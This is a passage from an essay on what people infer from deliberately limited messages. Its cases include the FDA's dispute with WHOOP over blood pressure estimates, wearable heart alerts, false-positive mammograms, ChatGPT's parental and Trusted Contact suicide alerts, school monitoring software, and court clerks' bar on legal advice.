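The FDA wrote the new guidance after a public argument with WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band. In May 2025 the company introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to WHOOP, the wearer calibrates it once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The band then uses her heart rate and blood flow during sleep to estimate her blood pressure, and the app shows her the systolic and diastolic numbers each morning.

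The FDA met the company twice that month, then set out its objections in its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July. It held that an estimate of blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the feature was therefore a medical device, although the company denied any diagnostic purpose. It cited the app's gauge, which used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range, and the promise of "medical-grade" insights on WHOOP's website. The FDA thought the company's disclaimers did not outweigh any of this, and it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension despite them.

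The agency also worried that a falsely low estimate from the band could reassure someone with hypertension. If her doctor then measured a high value, they might both put it down to nerves about the visit, and she might go without treatment for a disease that often has no symptoms.

WHOOP replied in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that the feature was a wellness tool, which the Cures Act exempts, and that it clearly told members during set-up and in the app not to use it for medical decisions. A month after the FDA's warning, the company was still refusing to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

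The lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) took the company's side on the main point in *Blood Pressure Rising*, arguing that a product's intended use has long depended on what its maker claims for it. The FDA has a separate category for wellness oximeters, even though the blood oxygen they measure is as closely associated with disease as blood pressure is. The same oximeter needs clearance if its maker intends it for hospitals. The consultant Blythe Karow (2026) argued similarly in *WHOOP, There It Is* that weight is inherently associated with obesity, yet nobody needs the FDA's permission to sell a bathroom scale.

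The two sides were close to arguing over Grice's two senses of "mean". For the lawyers, intended use resembles what a speaker means, so a sincere disclaimer helps to settle it. The FDA, in using the phrase "inherently associated", treated the reading more like spots that mean measles. A reading of 160 over 100 is a sign of hypertension whoever displays it and whatever they say about it. The FDA seems to have been right about how people would use the number, although, as Karow objects, it did not say how many people used it that way or how it knew. But the critics were right that this argument has no obvious limit, since almost anything a wearable measures is a sign of some disease. The law falls between the two positions, because the regulation that the FDA cited allows a maker's intent to be shown by how it designs and distributes a product, as well as by what it says.

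Karow also looked at what WHOOP implied. WHOOP had written that "higher" blood pressure may indicate poor sleep, and she thinks the FDA misread this as "high". "Higher" can mean higher than your own average, which is a wellness matter, whereas "high" suggests a clinical cut-off. Her reading of the sentence alone is fair, but members saw their numbers on a coloured gauge with a target range, which encouraged them to compare the two. WHOOP also sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical devices. Karow thought this suggested to customers that blood pressure belonged with the medical features, while WHOOP was telling the FDA the opposite.

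The January 2026 guidance mostly gave WHOOP what it wanted. Blood pressure estimates from a light sensor can now count as a wellness feature if the company has validated them and doesn't claim they are medical-grade. In June, FDA closed the matter, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified" (*Closeout Letter*, 2026). A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the modifications included moving the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think the app was classifying blood pressure clinically.

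WHOOP changed how its dial sorts a member's readings, but she still sees her two numbers in the app. She can look up the clinical cut-offs in a few seconds and sort the readings herself. Who does the sorting matters a great deal to the regulator, because WHOOP is responsible only for its own comparisons. It matters less to a member who already knows what a high reading is.

### How "may be helpful" becomes a warning

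Blood Pressure Insights shows people numbers, but the four conditions cover messages. Suppose a wristband displays this message: "Some of your readings this week were outside your wellness range. Evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful." It names no disease and contains no threshold, so it seems to meet the conditions.

The second sentence has little literal content, since evaluation by a professional *may* be helpful to anybody on any day. So the wearer will assume that the company had a reason to send it to her today, after two hundred mornings without a message. She takes it as advice, and since advice is meant to help the hearer, she wonders how a doctor could help her. If she feels well, a doctor can do little except find something wrong or rule it out. She therefore also takes the advice as a warning, although it doesn't mention harm.

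The FDA's conditions make this inference safer for her to draw. A company may send the notification only when readings leave the range appropriate for wellness use, so anyone who knows the rule can treat the message as a code, like the three rings on the bus. The company is not allowed to call the reading abnormal, but a reading outside the appropriate range is hard to distinguish from an abnormal one.

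The conditions do remove some information, since the wearer doesn't learn which disease, if any, the company suspects. If she has never heard of the rule, she may conclude, like the clinic's patient, that the illness was too serious to mention. Or she might assume the company would have told her if it suspected a serious illness, and put off seeing a doctor. The company can't easily correct either mistake, because it would have to say which disease she does or doesn't have.

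Most companies would add a disclaimer, such as "This product does not diagnose any medical condition". The disclaimer may matter in a dispute over what the company intended, but it cancels little of the warning, for the same reason that the tutor's disclaimer did little to help Jones.

### What an alert is worth as evidence

The wearer can also ignore what the company meant and treat the alert as evidence. Suppose 10,000 people wear a device and 2% of them have some illness. The device sends an alert to 80% of those who are ill and to 1% of those who are well. (These numbers are invented.)

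| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Well | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |
| Share who are ill | 62% | 0.4% | 2% |

An alert raises a wearer's chance of being ill from 2% to about 62%, and silence lowers it to about 0.4%. The alert's wording doesn't affect these figures. "Evaluation may be helpful", a purple light and the name of the disease would all raise the chance to about 62%, as long as the device sent them to the same people. Removing the name does make it harder for the wearer to know *which* illness has become more likely, unless she can infer it from what the device measures, which is easy with a blood pressure monitor.

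The company can only weaken the inference by changing who gets the alert. If the device also alerted 20% of healthy people, someone who got an alert would have only a 7.5% chance of being ill. But the number of healthy people told to consider seeing a doctor would rise from 98 to 1,960. A uniform policy, such as sending everyone a reminder every January, would avoid the inference altogether.

The chance of illness after the same alert also varies from person to person. If the illness affects only 0.2% of wearers in their twenties, an alert would raise their chance of having it to about 14%. A young wearer would probably like to know this, but the company couldn't tell her without naming the illness, which the rule forbids.

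Silence is even harder to interpret, because a wearer can't tell from it whether the device is good. If the device caught only 10% of those who are ill, hearing nothing would lower her chance of being ill from 2% to 1.8%. She may be more reassured than that small drop justifies, especially if she thinks the government has checked the device. The FDA warns that covering a product under its wellness policy does not mean anyone has shown it to be safe or effective.

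### What wearers do after an alert

The best data on real alerts come from the Apple Heart Study, which Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) reported in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*. The FDA's four conditions did not shape the study's notifications, because they came several years later. The watch checked for an irregular pulse, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke.

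The review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that the study enrolled 419,297 people with no known atrial fibrillation and followed them for a median of 117 days. In that time, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received a notification. Stanford Medicine (2019), whose researchers ran the study with Apple, presented this low rate as an answer to fears that watches would alarm healthy people. Among participants aged 65 or over, the rate was 3.2%, according to a joint statement by heart-rhythm societies, the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021).

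Participants who received a notification could talk to a study doctor by video and were mailed a patch that recorded their heart rhythm for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned a patch with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. This understates how often the watch was right, because the disorder comes and goes and the patch arrived later. When the watch sent a notification while the person was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. A wearer therefore had good reason to take the notification as a sign of heart trouble. The study can't show how reliably the absence of a notification indicated the absence of atrial fibrillation, since people who received no notification got no patch. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, a 2025 perspective, notes that nobody knows what share of cases these watches catch in different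 populations.

Perez and colleagues found that 57% of the notified participants who answered a survey after 90 days had contacted a health professional outside the study, even though the study had offered them its own doctor. So the notification worked as advice for many of them.

The 2025 perspective estimates that half a billion watches worldwide have suitable sensors. Even at the Apple study's rate of 0.52%, notifications from all these watches would reach about 2.6 million people every four months.

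There is less evidence on how people feel after an alert. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* reports on 86 people who contacted a research team after a device flagged their heartbeat as irregular. Of the 76 the team assessed for anxiety, 34% had mild anxiety about the notification and 8% had moderate anxiety. Only five of the 86 turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Most of the alerts came from home blood pressure monitors rather than watches, and worried people may have been more likely to get in touch, so the anxiety percentages are a rough guide at best.

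*Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* reports interviews with patients who used a watch to record their heart rhythm. The interviews suggest that normal feedback made patients feel safe and abnormal feedback could make them anxious. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, a trial with older stroke survivors, reports that alerts worsened patients' view of their own physical health. The researchers had designed their software to keep false alerts rare for this reason.

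### Women called back after mammograms

Researchers have studied false alarms for much longer in breast screening. When a woman's mammogram looks abnormal, the clinic asks her to return for more tests, and most of the women who return do not have cancer. She learns from the request that her mammogram looked abnormal, which is more than a wellness device is allowed to convey. But the request isn't a diagnosis, and nobody knows yet whether she has cancer.

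Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, followed women from two Danish programmes that screened about 30,000 people in a year and recalled 590. Of the 454 recalled women who took part, 174 had breast cancer and 272 did not. Each recalled woman filled in a questionnaire at the clinic before any further tests. Brodersen and Siersma also recruited 864 women with normal results.

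On a dejection scale from 0 to 18, recalled women who turned out to have cancer scored 6.3 points higher than women with normal results, and recalled women who turned out not to have cancer scored 5.9 points higher. Both recalled groups had received the same request, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance on this scale and on the seven others they completed that day. The gap between the recalled women and those with normal results may be somewhat exaggerated, because the women with normal results answered by post a week after their good news.

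Their fear was proportionate to the evidence. About 38% of the recalled participants had cancer, compared with probably less than 1% of everyone screened. A recalled woman who thought she might well have cancer was right about the probability, even if she later turned out to be healthy.

The effects continued after the final diagnosis. A month later, women found not to have cancer were doing better than women with it but worse than women with normal results. After three years they still scored worse than women with normal results on all twelve of the study's measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only four. Some of these measures count any change in a woman's outlook on life, including a welcome one, so a high score does not always mean distress. *Long term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening* (2023) reports that differences remained 12 to 14 years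 after screening.

*Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography* (Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen, 2015) compared women from the same study who got the all-clear at the recall visit with women who waited longer, in some cases more than 120 days. It found no significant difference on the questionnaire designed for screening. This suggests that a quick follow-up may not undo the effect of the recall, though a study of 272 women split into four groups could miss a moderate difference.

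Other studies are more reassuring. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed Norwegian women 18 months after screening. Most of those who had a false alarm remembered it as one minor stress among many, and 98% said they would attend again. But anxiety about breast cancer was more common after a false alarm (29%, against 13% after a normal result), and 5% described the false alarm as the worst thing that had ever happened to them. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* found that European studies tended to report lasting effects, while an American one found only a passing rise in anxiety. The European studies used a questionnaire about screening and the American one used a short test of general anxiety, so they may have measured different things.

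What women say about attending again may also differ from what they do. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women returned after a normal result but only 61% after a false alarm that required another scan within a short time. Other data in the review show a drop of only about 3%. If false alarms from watches had a similar effect, some people would stop wearing the watch or ignore the next alert, including some whose next alert was correct.

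### When European law treats advice as medical

European law draws the line somewhat differently. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. For example, the kind of wooden stick used in an ice lolly is a medical device when a manufacturer sells it for examining throats. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a chatbot that supports people after a stroke. Two design researchers listed the choices a developer could make, and four legal scholars reviewed the likely legal result of each until they all agreed. Their conclusions are expert opinion, and a regulator or court could disagree.

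Whether a chatbot has a medical purpose depends largely on what they call *actionability*, which is how directly a reply guides what the user does about her health. A chatbot that states that facial drooping and arm weakness may indicate a stroke is giving general education. Telling a user that she may be having a stroke if she has these symptoms, and should seek emergency care, applies the same knowledge to her and recommends an action. A chatbot designed to assess symptoms and steer people to treatment in this way probably has a medical purpose.

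Marsfeldt and colleagues think a chatbot has a medical purpose if it systematically evaluates information about a user and then makes recommendations for that user's case, but not if it merely encourages the user to consult a clinician. They think advice based on a user's known condition or predicted needs is likely to count as medical, while a tip of the day that every user receives is unlikely to.

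This test matches how alerts convey information better than the FDA's conditions do. A wearer can learn something about herself from advice that depends on her data, however mildly the company words it, but not from a tip that everyone receives. The wristband checks her readings before suggesting that she see a professional, so it evaluates her information and advises her on that basis. It might therefore count as a medical device in Europe even if it met all four of the FDA's conditions, although Marsfeldt and colleagues were writing about chatbots and did not consider this case.

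In places, their analysis still relies on differences in wording that wouldn't matter to a listener. In one example, a patient asks the chatbot, "I'm supposed to take anticoagulants in the morning, right?" If the chatbot replies that according to her medical record she should take them at noon, it is only retrieving stored information. If it replies "No" and then gives the same time, it is correcting her treatment, which may make the chatbot a medical device. But a patient who asks about the morning and hears "noon" will understand that the answer is no, so both replies correct her.

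## Automatic alerts to a parent, friend or school

Some systems send their alerts to someone other than the user, such as a parent, a friend or a school counsellor. The recipient gets a fixed message saying that someone they know may be at risk, usually of suicide, and often can find out more only by asking that person. By contrast, someone who gets a suggestion from her watch to see a doctor can compare it with how she feels.

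### How ChatGPT's alerts work

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began offering alerts to parents in September 2025. According to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company a month earlier, accusing it of helping their son explore methods.

A parent and a teenager have to link their accounts before the parent can receive alerts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software then looks for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists two reasons for an alert that the company added later: possible disordered eating, and the closure of the teenager's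 account over conversations about violence.

The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, links to support. The alert doesn't quote the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't share the conversation on request. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, told Axios that the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy against giving parents enough information to act on. At launch, parents could expect an alert within hours of the software flagging a conversation, according to a WIRED report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

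In May 2026 the company introduced a similar feature for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept an invitation explaining the role.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact, and suggests ways to begin.
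3. Trained reviewers look at the situation, usually, OpenAI hopes, in under an hour.
4. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message.

A sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells the contact that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", and that OpenAI is sharing this so the contact can reach out. It adds that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe, that the system may have misread the conversation, and that the contact should call emergency services if worried about immediate safety. The contact doesn't see the conversation.

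### What the recipient can work out

Suppose Anna has named her brother Tom as her contact, and he reads in this message that she discussed suicide. Tom knows she hasn't discussed it with him, so he also learns that she confided in a chatbot something she was keeping from her family.

Although the alert is worded cautiously, Tom can infer that somebody thought Anna's conversation was grave, because OpenAI sends nothing about most such conversations. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If Tom has read how the feature works, he also knows that the software had to flag the conversation and a trained reviewer had to find it worrying before OpenAI sent the alert. As with the wristband's alert, milder wording wouldn't change his conclusion.

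Tom will also infer that he shouldn't wait until the weekend to call. The message doesn't say so, but it asks him to reach out and mentions the emergency services, which would be odd if the matter could wait. Parents have even more reason to think so, since Awesome Capital's repost quotes Jonas as promising to contact them "in every way we can". Yet the sample message says only that OpenAI detected the conversation "recently", so Tom can't tell whether Anna wrote to ChatGPT twenty minutes ago or that morning.

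The warning that the system may have misread the conversation does little to reassure him because, like the clinic's disclaimer, it goes to everyone.

### What withholding the details does

Anna may have written about her marriage, her debts or Tom himself, and he learns none of it. OpenAI always withholds the conversation, so Tom can't infer from its absence how bad the conversation was. He may remember this policy because he recently accepted an invitation that explained the feature. A parent who linked accounts a year ago and has forgotten the rules may conclude, as the clinic's patient did, that the details were too terrible to pass on.

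Under the same policy, very different conversations can produce the same message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 conversations that lead to an alert involve a plan for that night and the other 90 involve something less urgent. A recipient who understood the system perfectly would put the chance of a plan at 10%. One more sentence of detail might reassure 90 recipients and prompt the other 10 to leave at once. Without it, some recipients will be more frightened than necessary, and others will respond too slowly.

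Tom doesn't have to believe the worst explanation to act on it, because even a 10% chance that his sister is in danger tonight is reason enough to drive to her flat. But he will probably spend the drive imagining the worst, and fear can affect how he speaks to her. *Parents of Adolescents Who Experience Suicidal Phenomena*, a review of research on parents who discovered that a child was suicidal, found that shock and anxiety were typical and that some parents reacted with anger. One of the studies it covers suggests that not knowing the reasons may have contributed to their hostility. These parents hadn't learned of the risk from a stripped-down alert, so the comparison is only suggestive.

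OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises anyone who receives an alert to keep the conversation general at first, for example with "I care about you, and I wanted to check in". But ChatGPT has already told Anna that it might notify Tom. If he rings an hour later to ask how she is feeling, she will infer that it did, and she may wonder how much he has read. OpenAI also suggests saying that she hasn't seemed like herself lately. If Tom had noticed nothing before the alert, this would mislead her, and she might well realise it. He would probably do better to mention the alert and explain that he hasn't seen what she wrote.

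A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. Even if the notice gives no reason, the parent may suspect one, since a teenager with nothing to hide has less cause to unlink. So a teenager who wants more privacy must either stay linked or set off a message that looks like evidence of a secret.

### What parents feel and do

No published study seems to have measured what people believe after receiving one of ChatGPT's alerts. The closest evidence concerns MMGuardian, a paid app that parents use to monitor a child's phone. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 parents who had recently received a suicide alert from the app.

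The parents were worried, but most don't seem to have assumed the worst. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average concern was 2.1. They rated the risk that the child was thinking about suicide at 1.7 and the risk of an attempt at 0.8. They agreed most strongly with the thought "We'll get through this" (2.9), followed by "I am responsible" (2.5). The second thought suggests that parents may take an alert about a child as a criticism of themselves, even though nobody meant it as one.

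About three quarters of the parents asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts, which experts recommend. Nearly half limited the time the child spent alone, about a third locked away dangerous items, and nearly a third restricted the child's phone or other devices. A child could easily take the device restrictions as punishment for writing something honest. Burke and colleagues asked the parents, but not the children, how the alert had affected their relationship. Most parents thought it had improved the relationship, but about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them.

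There are good reasons to expect stronger reactions to ChatGPT's alerts. The MMGuardian parents had received an average of 15 suicide alerts, so many of the parents were used to them. They could also review an alert and sometimes quickly see that it came from slang or concerned somebody else, which a parent can't do with a message from OpenAI. But the study left out parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, so it overstates how much a typical MMGuardian alert worries parents.

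Instagram's alerts fall between the two. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains that the company alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if a teenager makes several attempts in quick succession to look up suicide or self-harm. These alerts describe what the teenager did, whereas OpenAI's give a judgement of how serious it was. A parent told about searches can ask whether they were for a school project. But the searches that trigger an alert range from the word "suicide" to phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to harm themselves, so the parent still has many possible explanations to consider.

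Andy Burrows, who runs the British suicide-prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, objected to Instagram's plan, telling DESIblitz that "these flimsy notifications will leave parents panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversations that follow. Meta includes expert advice with each alert, and accepts that some alerts will go to parents who have no real cause for concern.

### Why send them anyway

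The main argument for these alerts is that many families would otherwise not know that their child might be at risk. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm said they had never told their parents. In their own survey, 32% of parents first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. A false alarm may frighten a family for an evening and damage some trust, but that is less serious than a death that an alert might have prevented. OpenAI likewise admits that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, but would rather do that than "stay silent".

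A message without details is also enough for the recipient's first step. Whether Anna wrote one bleak sentence or a detailed plan, Tom should contact her, listen and ask plainly whether she is thinking about suicide. The details matter more for later decisions, such as whether to stay the night, and by then he can ask her about them. This argument is weaker if she doesn't answer the phone, because he then has to decide what to do without the details.

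Trusted Contact has an advantage over the alerts to parents, because the person at risk chooses who is alerted. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's support groups wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which may make them reluctant to name anyone. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures, and the reporter and several other users she asked had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature.

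### Alerts to schools

American schools have used monitoring software for much longer, and their experience provides some evidence of how often alerts are wrong. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used it. Gaggle, one of the largest monitoring companies, covers about 6 million students. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, explain that its software scans what students write on school accounts and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to the company's reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they think it might be serious, and phone if the danger seems imminent.

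School staff can look at what the student wrote, so they can count mistakes. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. OpenAI's reviewers may apply a stricter test, so this rate doesn't transfer to ChatGPT. But a parent who gets a mistaken alert from ChatGPT can usually discover the mistake only by asking the child, and a child in real danger might also say that nothing is wrong.

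Alerts were also too common for all of them to indicate unusual danger. Bryan and Lurye report that in Vancouver, Washington, alerts flagged about 10% of the district's students within a year, and about a quarter of students at one arts school. A counsellor who sees several alerts a month learns that essays and short stories trigger some of them. Parents don't have that experience, but in Vancouver the staff see the alert first, and one counsellor said the district contacted parents immediately in only about half of cases. The counsellor can then answer the parents' questions, but no one does this for Tom.

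Some adults treated an alert as an accusation even when they could see the text. A Lawrence student named Morris said that security guards took her out of class for questioning that was "very accusatory in the beginning", according to a Washington Post report excerpted by the AI Incident Database. She later worked out that the software had flagged a portrait of two girls in tank tops. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old made an offensive joke in a chat with friends that read as a threat to kill people. Officers arrested her that morning, and Lurye reports that she spent the night in a cell and that a court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother said the context showed that the joke wasn't a threat.

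It is hard to say who was responsible for the girl being arrested and held in a cell, because each party could point to a rule or to someone else's decision. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the product as intended, because its purpose is to let staff step in before the police need to. The girl's parents sued the school system.

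In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts. These numbers don't show how many of the students needed to be hospitalised. Lurye quotes a lawyer who said that a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic.

The schools also show why OpenAI might withhold details. An advocate in Durham, North Carolina, told the school board that a student's unsupportive family had learned the student was LGBTQ+ because of a self-harm alert. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023. In Oklahoma, a student told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. If ChatGPT passed on whole conversations, some users would probably become equally careful, leaving less for an alert to detect.

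Some students did get help in time. Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been trafficked knew that a staff member read whatever Gaggle caught, and used it to ask for help. Still, Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or violence. No study appears to have measured what school staff believe when an alert arrives.

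A school program called Alongside gives students a chance to correct the software before it alerts anyone. As *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes, its chatbot tells a student that it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it is right. If the student confirms a severe problem, school staff receive the worrying message and the student's answers to further questions. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. This should spare some students an accusatory interview, but a student who is in danger and denies it may wait up to a day for help.

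## Court staff and software that may supply forms but not legal advice

Clerks in American courts also work under an output restriction. They may give the public *legal information* (facts about the law and how the courts work) but not *legal advice* (guidance about what a particular person should do). For example, a clerk can tell a tenant how to answer an eviction claim but can't tell her whether to answer it.

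Many people depend on what court clerks can tell them. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (Greacen, 2022) cites studies in which at least one side had no lawyer in 76% of civil cases outside family law and 72% of family cases. Greacen, a former court administrator, proposed the distinction between legal information and legal advice in 1995, and at least 38 states have since adopted it in their policies or training.

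States also ban the *unauthorised practice of law*, legal work by unlicensed people, to protect the public from bad advice. Greacen thought this ban was a poor guide for clerks, because even judges had declined to define the practice of law. He worried more that a clerk who advised one side would make the court partial. He was not very worried about clerks making mistakes, since lawyers themselves ask them how court procedures work. He proposed that staff let the person at the counter make every decision about what to do.

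Court policies now exempt clerks who follow this rule from the ban on unauthorised practice of law. Companies and typists have no such exemption, so it can be illegal for them to sell help that clerks provide for free.

### What clerks may say

The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2015) gives clerks model answers to common questions, including these:

| Question | May the clerk answer it? | Suggested response |
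|---|---|---|
| How do I file a small claims action? | Yes | Explain the form, the fee and the next steps |
| Would a small claims action or a civil action be better? | No | Suggest a lawyer, a legal organisation or the law library |
| What can I do if I can't afford the filing fee? | Yes | Say that there is a form for people unable to pay |
| Should I list my parents' gift as my separate property? | No | Suggest a lawyer or a legal clinic |
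| My neighbours leave their children alone all day. Isn't that neglect? | No | Offer a referral to Child Protective Services |

The last response partly answers the question, even though the clerk declines to answer it. The clerk is following a script and would offer the same referral to anyone who asked, but the caller will probably think the clerk mentioned Child Protective Services because the story did not sound harmless.

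The Texas guide addresses one kind of implied advice by telling clerks to describe all the appropriate options, because "providing only some of the options may indirectly influence a decision". The Illinois Supreme Court Commission on Access to Justice's *What is Legal Information?* (2024) recommends the same, so that staff don't steer anyone. If a clerk lists all three approved ways of delivering court papers to the other side, the listener can't infer anything from which ones the clerk chose to mention.

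Illinois goes further with fee waivers by requiring staff to give the waiver form to anyone who asks about fees, or even comments on them, whether or not staff think that person qualifies. A clerk who offered the form only to people who looked poor would in effect be telling them that they looked poor. A newer desk card, Illinois Courts' *What information Can I Provide to Court Users?* (2025), has staff inform all court users about waivers. This uniform policy has little downside because a judge decides later who qualifies.

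Clerks can follow the guidance and still imply advice. In Illinois, clerks should not second-guess a person's choice of form when she files it, even if they think the choice is wrong, but they may tell her about the other options. If a clerk reads her form and then mentions that other forms exist, she will conclude that she has the wrong one. When a person asks whether to accept a settlement or go to trial, Greacen suggests that staff offer a handout on preparing for trial and add that the decision is hers. She may think the clerk favours a trial, because she asked about two options and the handout covers only one. A handout covering both would avoid this.

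### What a form implies

States disagree about whether clerks may choose a form for someone. The Oregon Judicial Department's *Providing Information vs. Giving Legal Advice* forbids staff to recommend one form over another if more than one option exists. In Illinois, staff can identify the form people need "based on their description of their situation". This is hard to reconcile with the Illinois guide's definition of legal information, under which staff shouldn't need to know the details of a case to provide it. Greacen reports that some courts used to insist that people choose their own forms. Courts now generally accept that staff should supply the form that achieves the person's stated objective.

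Handing someone a form is more likely to imply legal advice if she has described her situation than if she has stated an objective. If a tenant asks a clerk for the form to request a later hearing date, she has already decided what to do, so she learns almost nothing about her legal position from the form. Another tenant says only that her landlord changed the locks while she was at work. The clerk has one form for answering an eviction claim and another for seeking an urgent order to let a tenant back in, and hands her the second. She has heard no advice, but she will conclude that the law may be on her side and that she should act quickly.

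She is probably right that the clerk thought form B fitted her story, but she would be wrong to infer that she will win, since the form only lets her ask. The better she could have predicted the clerk's choice, the less she learns from it. The tenant who wanted a later hearing could predict exactly which form she would get, so she learned nothing from the clerk's choice.

Statistics can also imply advice. Greacen quotes a proposal by Tom Clarke, writing for the National Center for State Courts, that court websites publish what usually happens to people who take each course of action. Clarke thought this would not raise a legal advice issue, because the website would describe outcomes without recommending anything. But if a website showed that one course succeeded four times as often as another, most readers could tell which to choose without a recommendation.

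### A typist with four sets of divorce papers

*Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh*, decided by the Supreme Court of Florida in 1978, is one of the best-known cases about choosing forms. Marilyn Brumbaugh, who was not a lawyer, advertised a secretarial service and charged $50 to prepare papers for do-it-yourself divorces. She asked each customer whether the divorce involved custody, child support or alimony, then chose one of her four sets of papers and filled it in. She also told customers where to file the papers and what testimony the court would need.

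Brumbaugh had helped several hundred people in two years, all with uncontested divorces. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, brought the case without a complaint from any of her customers. The evidence showed that none of them had thought she was a lawyer.

The court held that Brumbaugh could sell blank forms and printed explanations for the general public, and could type up whatever her customers had written. But she could not ask or answer questions about which forms a customer might need, how best to fill them in, where to file them or how to present evidence. She could not even correct her customers' errors and omissions.

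The court's reason was that Brumbaugh's customers clearly "placed some reliance upon her" to prepare the right papers, although she never claimed to be a lawyer. When she gave a customer one of the four sets, she implied that it was the right one for that customer's divorce. The court's ban covers choosing a set for a customer as well as giving spoken advice. The case doesn't show how the court would have treated a silent choice on its own, because Brumbaugh also gave explicit instructions.

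In the same decision, the court relaxed Florida's ban on selling forms with instructions. It accepted other states' reasoning that instructions addressed to everyone are not advice about anyone's specific problem.

According to The Florida Bar, the state softened its ban on talking in 1987, when an amendment allowed non-lawyers to have limited conversations with customers completing forms approved by the Supreme Court. A form seller may now point out a mistake on one of these forms. For other forms, the rules that The Florida Bar (2026) published in February still describe the permitted service as typing in information that the customer has provided in writing.

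### Software that makes the choice

By the 1990s, software could ask Brumbaugh's questions. Quicken Family Lawyer, made by Parsons Technology, offered forms such as wills, with instructions for completing them. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, appeared in the program to guide users. According to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the program asked questions to find the form that best suited the user, and its disclaimer appeared only when someone first started it.

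In January 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling the program was the practice of law and banned its sale in the state. According to the Casebriefs summary, the court reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form requires legal skill. That reasoning would cover advice implied by the selection of a form.

The Texas legislature then changed the law so that selling software is not the practice of law if the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit therefore vacated the judgment and the ban in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* (1999).

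A program sold in Texas can now ask the same questions and choose the same will, as long as it carries the notice. The notice changes who is responsible for the choice but, like the clinic's disclaimer, probably has little effect on what the buyer infers. If a program asks a woman about her children and her house and then produces a will, she will assume it suits someone with her children and house.

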